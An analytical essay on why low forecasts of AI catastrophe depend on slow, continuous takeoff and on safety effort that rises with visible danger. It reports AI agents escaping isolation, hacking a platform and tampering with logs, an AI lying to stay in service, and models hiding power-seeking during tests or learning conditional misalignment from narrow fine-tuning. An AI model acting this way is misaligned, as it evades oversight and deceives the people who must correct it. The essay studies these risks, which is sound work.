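# How forecasts of rising AI safety effort depend on slow, continuous takeoff

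## Safety effort, takeoff speed and continuity: the basic ideas

Some researchers forecast a low risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence because they expect people to fix AI's dangers as they appear. What pace of AI progress would that require?

Catastrophe in this literature usually means human extinction, or people permanently losing control of the future to AI systems that pursue goals nobody wanted. Safety effort is the work people do to prevent it, including research on making AI systems behave as intended, as well as testing, monitoring, security and regulation. Every forecast of the risk has to assume something about how much of this work people will do.

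### Effort that responds to danger

Suppose two towns sit on the same river. One built a levee in 1960 and has not changed it since, while the other raises its levee after each flood. To estimate the first town's flood risk over the next fifty years, an engineer needs the levee's height and the river's flood history. For the second town, the engineer also has to guess how the townspeople will respond to future floods.

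Economists call a quantity endogenous when the process under study determines it. Endogenous safety effort is safety work that increases or decreases with the danger people see. Fixed effort is an amount the forecaster sets in advance. Real effort mixes the two, since a company may have a fixed safety budget for the year but double it after a bad incident. Low forecasts of AI risk tend to rely on endogenous effort, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has defended such a forecast partly on these grounds.

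The second town does well if floods come years apart and each is a little higher than the last. The town learns from the minor damage how high to build, and the builders finish before the next flood. This fails if the floods come too close together for the builders to finish. It also fails if one flood is twice as high as any before it. The quiet years beforehand are then little help, because nobody had seen a reason to build that high, unless someone had worked it out from theory.

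The wet cellars are a warning, which here means an observable failure or test result, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger stronger systems would pose. In AI, a warning could be a test in which a coding assistant hides its own mistake from the person checking its work. The response lag is the time from a warning to working protection. It includes noticing the problem, deciding to act, developing a remedy and deploying it, and any of these steps can take up most of the lag.

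Even noticing a danger may be slow. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that annual assessments would come too slowly to inform decisions if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. With yearly reviews, a danger that arises at a random point in the year goes unreviewed for six months on average. They recommend continuously tracking several indicators, with monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

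### Speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at key work to far beyond it. Its speed is how much calendar time it takes, whereas "timelines" is the usual word for how long it will be until takeoff begins. A takeoff is continuous if each system is only somewhat better than the last, and discontinuous if a single system is suddenly far better. Speed and continuity can combine in any way.

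| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Over twelve years, each new model takes over a few more kinds of office and laboratory work. Its faults show up in use before its successor arrives. | A new training method turns a mediocre assistant into an expert scientist in one release. A shortage of chips then holds AI at that level for eight years. |
| Fast | A company's AI systems improve their own training code. Thirty versions follow in six months, each slightly better than the one before. | A training run starts from a useful research assistant and ends three weeks later with a system that outperforms every human expert. No version in between ever existed. |

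The top left cell is gradual takeoff, which is both slow and continuous, like the second town's river. There is no natural boundary between slow and fast. For endogenous effort, takeoff is slow or fast relative to the response lag, so a two-year takeoff could be slow for a company that retrains its models every few weeks and fast for a legislature.

People often take "continuous" to mean "slow", partly because of the field's own vocabulary. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) complains that writers had for years used "slow" for takeoffs that are merely smooth. A smooth takeoff may even take less calendar time than a sharp one. If AI helps to build better AI throughout, progress speeds up early, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to AI research until near the end.

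*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives a real example of progress that was both fast and continuous. In 2014 generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Researchers quickly made small improvements to one another's methods and used more computing power, and no project jumped far ahead of the others.

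The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, that illustrates the same point with numbers. The model rates an AI system by the "effective compute" used to train it, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The length of takeoff is the extra effective compute the stronger system needs divided by the rate at which effective compute grows, with both measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The median guess is a gap of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, which developers cross at about 1.3 a year, so takeoff lasts roughly three years. With a gap of 1 and a rate of 2 a year it lasts six months, and with a gap of 8 and a rate of 0.5 it lasts sixteen years. The longest of these takeoffs is 32 times as long as the shortest, but all of them are continuous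 because the model contains no jumps.

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) quotes a measure from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, which defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement. If test scores had been rising 5 points a year and one system gained 50, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Applying the measure takes some judgment because the result depends on which past trend is extrapolated. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the old trend would have found a discontinuity where a historian with a longer view sees one accelerating curve.

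### Ways to measure a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time it takes to get from a roughly human-level system to strong superintelligence, an intelligence vastly greater than that of all living people combined. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. On this scale Davidson's six months and three years are both moderate, although many people would now call six months fast.

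Bostrom starts timing takeoff only when AI reaches human level, but many of the warnings that endogenous effort relies on would come earlier, from weaker systems. There may also be no single starting point, because AI passes human ability at different tasks in different years. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* raises another objection, that safety depends on how much useful work people get done during the takeoff, and clock time is a poor guide to that. If better tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, they could do more than a year's work at the old rate in four days. The criticism is fair, but it applies best to research, since better programming tools do much less to shorten the time a government needs to pass a law.

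Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The test is attractive because it uses figures economists already collect and covers the years before the most powerful systems arrive. But *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that smooth progress can count as fast under this test if AI stays a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative.

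A reply beneath that post shows where the line between slow and fast takeoff falls. It assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was almost nothing and the total was about 1. With a little ordinary growth, the total therefore doubled over those four years, and the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Over the four years before it, the total has risen by about 12 percent plus ordinary growth. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output grew exponentially at a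 constant rate throughout.

So the test measures speed but hardly measures continuity. The reply gave a 40 to 50 percent chance that takeoff would be fast by this test, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary, and less than 10 percent to the really abrupt scenarios. Output is also a late signal, because businesses take time to adopt a technology and a system can be dangerous before they adopt it.

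Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to judge takeoff by how fast physical technology such as batteries, materials and robotics improves, partly because it is hard to say when AI has reached "superintelligence". In the classic fast scenario, AI improves itself for months inside data centres while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less. In the slow scenario, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and chip production, which take years to build and leave physical signs. People outside the AI companies would get far less notice in the fast scenario, even if the AI systems had improved smoothly.

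Davidson's measure starts earlier than Bostrom's. His full report, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate 100 percent. The measure tracks what AI is able to do, not what people use it for, and the model assumes no delay between developing and deploying a system. The model also assumes that capabilities improve continuously, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a jump is. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* concedes that the 20 percent starting point is arbitrary. In the median case, the quality of AI software doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years off, and every 0.2 years, about ten weeks, when it is one year off. A takeoff can therefore look slow when averaged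 over the whole span and still leave very little time at the end, when the danger is probably greatest.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, measures takeoff as the time from an Automated Coder to a top-expert-dominating AI. The first can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, and the second is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period includes the time when AI could speed up its own development the most. The measure is weak at its endpoint because the model is mainly about AI research, and the group describes its translation from research skill to general ability as very rough. The model also leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. The period it measures starts too late to include the failures of weaker systems, from which a safety researcher would hope to learn most.

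Even closely related models define timelines and takeoff differently. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "timelines" for the time until an Automated Coder or a superhuman AI researcher, and "takeoff" for the time from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence and beyond.

The choice of measure can determine whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. If AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in year 0, an Automated Coder arrived in year 5, and AI outdid the top experts at everything nine months later, takeoff would last nearly six years by Davidson's measure and nine months by the AI Futures Project's. A forecaster who counts on endogenous effort needs to know the time between the first convincing warning and the first system that could cause a catastrophe, and none of these measures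 captures that directly. I think Davidson's comes closest, if only because it starts early enough to include the weaker systems.

### From monthly danger to a probability

Forecasters usually give the risk of catastrophe as a single probability, but the danger builds up over time. The hazard rate is the chance per month that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all the months in question gives the cumulative hazard, H; where the rate h(t) varies smoothly, H is its integral over time. The probability of catastrophe by the end of the period is

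P = 1 − exp(−H)

The world survives a short stretch of time dt with probability 1 − h·dt, and it must survive every such stretch to reach the end of the period. Multiplying these probabilities together gives exp(−H), the chance of surviving the whole period, so P = 1 − exp(−H). At 1 percent a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the later months add risk only if the world has survived the earlier ones. The difference is large over longer periods: for ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent.

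Endogenous effort changes the sum by lowering the hazard rate. Suppose people learn enough from each year's warnings to halve the next year's rate. The yearly contributions to H are then 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and so on, which never add up to more than 0.24, so P stays below 22 percent however long the period lasts. With fixed effort, P was 70 percent after ten years. The difference depends entirely on people turning one year's warnings into protection by the start of the next. If AI made the same ten years of progress in six months, the first halving would come too late to matter, although the world would also spend less time exposed. Which effect is larger depends on whether danger accrues with each month spent alongside powerful systems (state risk) or with each gain in capability (step risk).

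## Forecasts that count on effort rising with danger

In August 2019 AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, about reasons to think AI will turn out safe by default. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, AI Impacts reports that he saw roughly a 90 percent chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, do nothing more to prevent it. The estimate was his own impression, before he adjusted for what other researchers thought, and he said that 90 percent felt far too confident. It covers only AI that pursues goals people did not want, so it leaves out misuse.

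### Where gradual takeoff enters Shah's 90 percent

Shah's strongest reason is gradual takeoff. If takeoff is gradual, some AI system will probably fail without causing extinction before any system can fail badly enough to cause it. Researchers would correct the fault while the system was in use, and learn from it. Shah expects them to fix the cause and not just the symptom, though he knows others doubt this.

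Shah cited fairness as a precedent. Once someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was the right decision because the benefits outweighed the harm. The precedent is evidence that researchers respond to a visible problem, but it is weaker evidence that they respond in time. An unfair system does limited damage while the research goes on, which may not be true of a system that can take over.

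Shah also relies on the developers' self-interest. Extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, so he doubts that they would race ahead with no thought for safety. He would worry more if whoever built powerful AI first could win everything. With a gradual takeoff, he expects only shifts in the balance of power, and no point when a developer could know it had won.

Shah thinks an AI that caused extinction would almost certainly have deceived people first, since otherwise they would have switched it off. He would therefore be very surprised if nobody had caught a weaker system deceiving people earlier. The interviewers asked whether researchers might mistake such an episode for an ordinary malfunction. He thought this unlikely but admitted he had no particular argument against it.

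His next reason is that AI should become easier to understand as it improves, because it will come to use concepts that people use, such as objects, causes and deception. His last reason concerns the classic arguments for danger, in which an AI consists of a goal and an all-purpose intelligence that can serve any goal. The AI systems of the time looked to him more like bundles of habits that had tended to earn reward in training. He said this mostly made him less confident in those arguments and was not an argument for safety.

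Most of this case depends on the first reason. Shah later wrote that three parts of it become quite weak if takeoff is discontinuous: seeing problems in advance, understanding AI more easily, and developers being cautious about racing. That leaves only his doubt about the classic picture of AI. In the interview he called gradual takeoff a crux, and said he would put the chance of doom at about 70 percent if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. He stressed that gradual did not necessarily mean slow in calendar time. But he agreed when an interviewer rephrased this as a takeoff with enough time to correct things, so his case needs some slowness as well as continuity.

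### Christiano, Gleave and Hanson

AI Impacts held similar conversations in 2019 with Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave and the economist Robin Hanson. All of them thought discontinuities were fairly unlikely and expected the problem to be easier to work on once there was more evidence about powerful AI. Their agreement is weak evidence of what researchers in general believed, because AI Impacts was looking for people who thought AI might be safe by default.

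Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent. This figure measures expected loss rather than the probability of catastrophe, so it could reflect a 10 percent chance of losing everything or a 20 percent chance of losing half. Part of his reasoning doesn't depend on later effort. He argued that few things can be this damaging, because a hundred separate threats that each reduced the future's value by a tenth would leave only about one part in 38,000. He also started from the presumption that developers will try to build AI that does what they want.

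He then weighed two arguments for danger. People may be unable to tell a well-meaning AI from one that behaves well only until it can seize power. They also have no precise definition of good behaviour to use in selecting the right systems. He weighed these against several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There may turn out to be no problem, a little effort may be enough to cope with it, or people may agree not to build the dangerous systems. Any one of these would prevent catastrophe. If, purely for illustration, each failed half the time and independently of the others, all three would fail one time in eight. Without effort or agreement, only the first would remain, and the risk would be one in two.

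Christiano expected that later work partly because he thought well-defined problems about algorithms usually get solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible. The lack of a solution in 2019 was therefore only weak evidence that the problem was hard. Even a proof of impossibility would help people agree to stop, since nobody wants to build AI that will turn on them. He also thought the case for danger was not yet compelling, which would explain why so few people were acting on it, and he expected more to act if it became compelling. Anyone who already found the case compelling would see the same inaction as a bad sign.

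He also thinks today's researchers need only leave the next generation of AI systems in at least as good a position as their own, since those systems will be more intelligent and better informed. Shah agreed with much of this, including the ten-year rule, but doubted that the rule applies to AI risk. Nobody has stated that problem without vague ideas such as "trying to do something", so he did not consider it well defined and thought it might take longer to solve.

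Gleave doubted that an AI starting with no resources or legal protection could defeat all of humanity. A sudden jump in ability might make that possible, but he saw little reason to expect one, because progress seemed to come from more computing power rather than fundamental insights. He expected AI researchers to solve the safety problems eventually, with better techniques that did not exist yet. He thought they were not already working on them because the work was premature. Gleave gave about a 10 percent chance that safety is as hard as the most pessimistic researchers believe, so that any design not built on mathematical principles would be unsafe. This is an estimate of how difficult the problem is, and Christiano's 10 percent measures something different.

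Hanson makes the plainest case for waiting. He expected AI to take centuries and to come from many narrow tools rather than one discovery. He thought it made sense for perhaps a hundred people to monitor the risk, but that society should otherwise save its resources until the problem is clear or there is a concrete design to work on, because most effort before then would be wasted. This advice is sound only if the problem becomes clear well before the catastrophe.

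Shah accepted most of Hanson's picture but expected one kind of lumpiness. He thought a few underlying abilities, such as learning from other people's culture, let humans learn so many different tasks. When AI reaches roughly human level in those abilities, the number of tasks at which it beats people could rise sharply, even though the abilities had improved smoothly. Anyone who judged the danger by counting those tasks would get little warning.

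### Ord's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Such a catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an irreversible collapse or dystopia. Ord started from what he took to be the overall expert view, that there is about a 1 in 2 chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task this century. He put the risk of catastrophe at about 1 in 5 if that happens, which makes 1 in 10 overall.

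Ord's estimate already includes a response. He wrote that his figures "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together", and that they would have been substantially higher under business as usual, with concern and resources staying where they were. For all the risks in the book combined, he compared business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets, a 1 in 3 risk, and he expected humanity to remove one in time, which lowers the risk to 1 in 6. If the same halving holds for AI alone, his 1 in 10 would have been 1 in 5 without the response, and 2 in 5 if such AI does arrive this century.

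Ord said that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent, so the effect of the response, a factor of two, is smaller than his stated uncertainty. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) questions whether even a factor of three is wide enough, and says it is unclear what the 1 in 10 covers. Ord mostly discusses an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing more power to AI systems. Which of these the estimate covers matters for any forecast that includes a response, because a failed attempt to seize control would alarm people far more than a gradual handover would.

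Commenters on the post debated whether there would be any warning before an AI catastrophe. One argued that AI catastrophes, unlike natural pandemics, do not have common smaller versions, because an AI with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity would probably have the means and motive to kill everyone. Someone replied that small disasters have generally come before large ones, but accepted that an AI might deliberately cause no harm until it could win. If the first commenter is right, accidents would come too late to prompt any effort, and people would have to act on test results.

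### Laws that arrive before the danger

*If your AGI x-risk estimates are low...* (Colbourn, 2023) asked people on a forum why they expected to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett answered with a scenario in which AI makes no sudden jump much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released within a few months of each other. Researchers therefore know roughly what AI will soon be able to do and how it could be dangerous. Before AI can take over, politicians pass wide-ranging laws that let governments monitor computing power and software. AI companies then spend many billions of dollars on safety to pass government audits and win the public's trust.

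Barnett put the chance that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone in the single digits. He added that progress without jumps could still be fast. But his scenario needs progress to be slow enough for legislation, and few legislatures could pass such laws during a six-month takeoff, even a smooth one. He gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment of any kind. In another scenario he described, people hand control to AI systems that are only slightly misaligned, and the systems' values drift until they stop listening to humans. This could happen without a sudden jump or deception, and there would be fewer warnings.

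Another answer, by David Johnston, attached a number to each step. He was at least 99 percent sure that people would keep investing in control of AI as much as recent experience seemed to warrant. He gave about a 65 percent chance that no sudden change would break their methods of control, in which case this common-sense investment would be enough. He gave about a 70 percent chance that human politics, with AI's help, would then produce an acceptable outcome. The product is 45 percent. He allowed some further chance for worlds in which the problem is harder but people invest more, and warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. They are still useful for showing that he was much less certain that experience would be a good guide than that effort would follow it.

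In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count society's response as one of four layers of protection. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming dangerous, humanity might ban it, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the philosophers estimate the probability that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have, and multiply these probabilities.

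A ban would require more than the regulation Barnett expects, because it would have to hold for thousands of years. People would also have to agree that AI threatens their existence, and every developer would have to give up a technology it has strong incentives to build. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Those accidents would have to be serious enough to persuade governments and happen early enough to leave time for negotiations.

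### Three baselines

A forecaster of AI risk can assume any of three levels of effort. "No response" means that people do no more than they do today, as in Ord's "business as usual". "Default response" means that they react to the danger as the forecaster expects. "Extra effort" is whatever a particular group adds to the default response.

A forecaster might believe that the risk is 20 percent with no response, 10 percent with the default response and 5 percent with a large extra research programme. She would answer 20 if a journalist asked where the world is heading unless people do more, 10 if a colleague asked what she expects to happen, and 5 if a donor asked how low the programme could bring the risk. All three answers are honest and consistent. The programme removes 5 percentage points of risk, because it lowers the risk from 10 percent to 5. If the donor subtracted 5 from 20 instead,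 the result would be 15, which includes the 10 points that other people's work would remove without the donor's money.

Shah gave several such figures in an online exchange after *The Precipice* came out. He compared his estimate of 1 in 10, which assumed no action from longtermists, with Ord's 1 in 5, which assumed that AGI arrives this century. He said his unconditional estimate would be 1 in 20 if longtermists could halve the risk, but called that figure "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10. When the other participant asked what the estimate would be if longtermists took a surprising amount of action, Shah guessed 1 in 25 or 1 in 30.

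| Baseline | Shah | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| No response | – | Substantially above 1 in 10; about 1 in 5 if his overall halving holds for AI |
| Default response | About 1 in 10, with everyone but longtermists responding | 1 in 10, with everyone responding |
| Extra effort | 1 in 20 with the longtermist work he expects; 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 with surprisingly much | Below 1 in 10 |

Shah's 1 in 10 includes all the work he expects from AI companies and from researchers outside the longtermist community, which is most of the endogenous effort in his argument, although the words "without additional intervention" can suggest that it assumes no response. Ord's 1 in 10 includes everyone's work, but also the even chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If AGI arrives and everyone responds, Ord's figure is 1 in 5 and Shah's is 1 in 20. Part of this fourfold gap may come from Ord counting more kinds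 of AI catastrophe.

Shah reported that Ord preferred not to condition on anything, because it is usually unclear what the condition means. "Business as usual", for example, could mean that safety budgets stay fixed, that they stay a fixed share of a growing industry's spending, or that companies keep reacting to accidents as they do now. But Ord liked "without action from longtermists" as a condition, because it is clear whose work the forecaster leaves out.

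Expected future effort also affects these forecasts' estimates of how much early work can reduce the risk. Shah thought that even a surprisingly large amount of longtermist work would lower the risk only from 5 percent to between 3 and 4 percent, partly because other people would do much of the easiest and most useful work anyway as the danger grew. If a fast takeoff left those people no time, the early work would replace theirs instead of adding to it, and would be worth more than he supposed. In the same exchange, he said his pessimism about discontinuous takeoff should perhaps add about 4 percentage points to his 5 percent estimate, nearly doubling it.

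Christiano thought that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut the loss from 10 percent to 5. So he and Shah both supposed that longtermists would halve the risk, while Ord supposed that humanity's response would. Halving is a natural guess when there is nothing to measure, and the forecasters' agreement on it does not confirm it.

### What Shah and Ord have said since

Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he still called catastrophic misalignment plausible but not what he expects by default. Misalignment means an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. His main reason is now that no argument shows catastrophic misalignment to be likely. For example, he thinks companies may well accidentally train AI to deceive, but they train it on tasks that last a month at most. He would expect such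 an AI to seek short-term rewards rather than develop long-term ambitions that would make it want to take over the world.

Shah's expectation that people will see many of the problems in advance and deal with them came first in 2019 but now comes after this, and he also qualifies it. At some point AI goes from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and an AI that knows where that point lies could behave well until then. Protective methods have to work before and after that point, but people can test them only before it. He thinks researchers can still make progress beforehand on the underlying problems, such as how to oversee an AI whose reasoning people cannot follow. Current models do not yet pose those problems, so their good behaviour does not reassure him much.

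The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, recorded the conversation in December 2025. According to his summary, Shah expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, to take years rather than months. Shah said capabilities would still improve smoothly relative to the computing power and labour that go into them, even if progress was fast in calendar time. He expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research, because the two are so similar. He is much less confident about governance, partly because the people who do it may not want to use AI.

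Shah made one exception to smooth progress. A model's tendency to misbehave can change sharply from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Behaviour could therefore worsen suddenly even while ability rises steadily, with no warning from the good record of earlier models.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his estimates had moved far. For AI, he thought the growing race between large companies was bad and the new interest from governments was good, so the overall picture was mixed. The talk also describes how people responded to Covid, which is evidence against the kind of response he had counted on, since Covid was a far more obvious warning than most AI failures are likely to be. Before Covid, Ord had thought that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger, but people did so for only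 a few months and then divided along the usual political lines. Biosecurity experts had expected governments to overspend on preparing for the next pandemic and then lose interest, but spending was disappointingly weak in Britain and weaker still in the United States.

By July 2026 Ord had made the link to gradual progress explicit. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he argues that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence. If progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of extrapolating, and self-preservation may then motivate them more than abstract arguments do. But if AI made five years of progress in one, he says, society could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise lead to regulation or better safety. Ord thinks self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion,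 but he finds one credible.

He wants a moratorium on superintelligence that lasts until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. His median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, though he cannot rule out that it will arrive within nine months. He told Wiblin that governments pay far too little attention to the possibility that it comes very soon.

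## From visible danger to protection: what each step needs

Shah, Ord and Barnett all expect people to see the danger from AI and respond in time. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2020 that gradual progress should give them enough warning to do so. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who quotes Garfinkel in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), thinks relying on this is overoptimistic. Splitting the argument into five premises makes their disagreement easier to follow, because a slow takeoff supports some of them much more than others.

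| Premise | Needs slowness? | Needs continuity? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI fails in small ways before it fails catastrophically. | No | Yes |
| 2. People recognise those failures for what they are. | No | No |
| 3. They fix the cause and not only the symptom. | No | No |
| 4. The fix is ready before AI reaches the next dangerous level. | Yes | Yes, unless a jump stops short of that level |
| 5. The fix still works on stronger systems. | Not if people can retest it on each new system | Yes |

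Premises 2 and 3 concern only whether people would recognise a failure and find its cause. The time this takes falls under premise 4 in the table. The argument depends on all five premises. If any one is false, AI may still turn out to be harmless, but not because people responded to warnings.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for OpenAI's strategy and separates the benefits of slowness from those of continuity. Slowness gives society time to work out a response, and to coordinate once the danger is clearer. Continuity prevents capabilities from suddenly exceeding what existing protections can handle. It also lets developers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, even if takeoff is fairly fast.

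### Small failures first

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for Shah's view that capabilities improve smoothly relative to their inputs. When computing power grows tenfold, average scores on broad collections of tests are predictable to within about 20 percentage points. Scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but usually by less than 50 points. The DeepMind researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to getting more than 90 percent right. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, after training computation increased more than tenfold.

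Some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time scores 11 percent, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time scores 60 percent, so a modest improvement in skill produces a large jump in the score. But Shah and colleagues admit that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and this seems especially true of an attempt to seize control. Shah and colleagues can accept sudden gains that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump in one narrow skill is less dangerous because the AI's other skills still limit what it can do.

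Smooth growth in ability doesn't guarantee small failures. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave where people can catch them, because they are worse at judging when they will get caught. Researchers can also try to provoke such behaviour in contained tests. But the most worrying behaviour is acting well during testing while planning to seek power afterwards. Only a fairly sophisticated system could do that, because it would have to understand itself, people, and the difference between a test and real use, so this kind of warning cannot come very early. It may not come at all, since an AI that understands why power is useful may also understand why it should hide its attempts to take it.

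Some small failures have already happened. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes one involving roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident supports premise 1 because people found out and nothing catastrophic happened, but the attempted tampering is a reason to doubt that later failures will be as easy to find.

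### Recognising a warning

In an online discussion of his 2019 interview, Shah said that for AI researchers to take the danger more seriously, they would have to believe that AGI was near and see an AI cause harm that it knew people did not want. He imagined a care robot that says all its patients are fine so that it can stay in service, until one dies and someone discovers the lie.

Another participant thought that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would change how the field works, and argued that by the time an AI could cause one, developers might be about to build systems they could not control at all. Shah thought a much smaller disaster would be enough if it made the risk vivid. If he is wrong, a gradual takeoff could produce plenty of warnings that nobody takes seriously until very late.

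Profitable industries have also played down warnings they understood. A participant in the same discussion feared that AI companies would behave like energy companies, many of which ignored or obscured the evidence on climate change. Accidents might seem tolerable beside large profits and real public benefits, and experts would disagree about how bad things could get. Carlsmith makes the same comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior government officials began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Although the danger emerged very gradually, the problem remained unsolved more than thirty years later.

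Shah again appealed to self-interest, arguing that climate change does little harm to the heads of energy companies personally, whereas extinction would kill the heads of AI companies too. That difference is real, but it restrains them only if they believe that running the next system might kill everyone, not merely cause another accident like the last one. Shah agreed that his story needs this risk to be common knowledge. He thought that was achievable because most AI researchers already accept that building AGI without some argument for its safety would be very risky. He granted that, other things being equal, risks that spare the present generation are more likely because people would care less about them. He also said that talking to governance researchers that week had made him less optimistic about avoiding a race.

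### Cause or symptom

Shah said the disagreement probably depends on whether AI researchers will solve the problems or apply superficial fixes that fail on stronger systems. His critics thought the field tended to try fixes until something seemed to work. One of them cited generative adversarial networks, which were early image generators. Researchers judged these mainly by how good the pictures looked, and took a while to notice that the networks left out whole classes of image. They later found only partial remedies.

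Shah answered that people wanted attractive pictures, and could use a different method if they wanted variety. He said much the same about unfair AI systems, which nobody thinks researchers have fixed. In his view, patches persist where little is at stake, so they are poor evidence of how researchers would respond to a threat to everyone's life.

The self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a harder example for Shah. According to the crash investigators, its software delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency because the developers worried about false alarms. The critic who raised the case saw this as a patch on a system that could not reliably tell safe situations from unsafe ones. Lives were at stake, and Shah accepted that the case counted against his position, though he guessed that the engineers or their managers had knowingly accepted the risk.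 He most wanted to see an example of a patch in real use where shutting the system down would have been the better decision.

Even people who want to fix the cause may fix only the symptom. Carlsmith points out that if developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. The training might even teach it which lies they can detect.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this kind of mistake directly. Researchers had found in 2025 that a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, may start to behave badly in general. It might praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and his co-authors examined three proposed remedies:

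- mixing the bad training examples with good ones
- training the model on good examples afterwards
- adding a note to the bad examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable, so that the model does not learn that it is a bad character

All three remedies worked on the standard tests, but the misbehaviour came back when a question resembled the bad training examples. In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, the training data was 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but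 the rate rose to 25 percent when the researchers told it to format its answers as a string of Python code.

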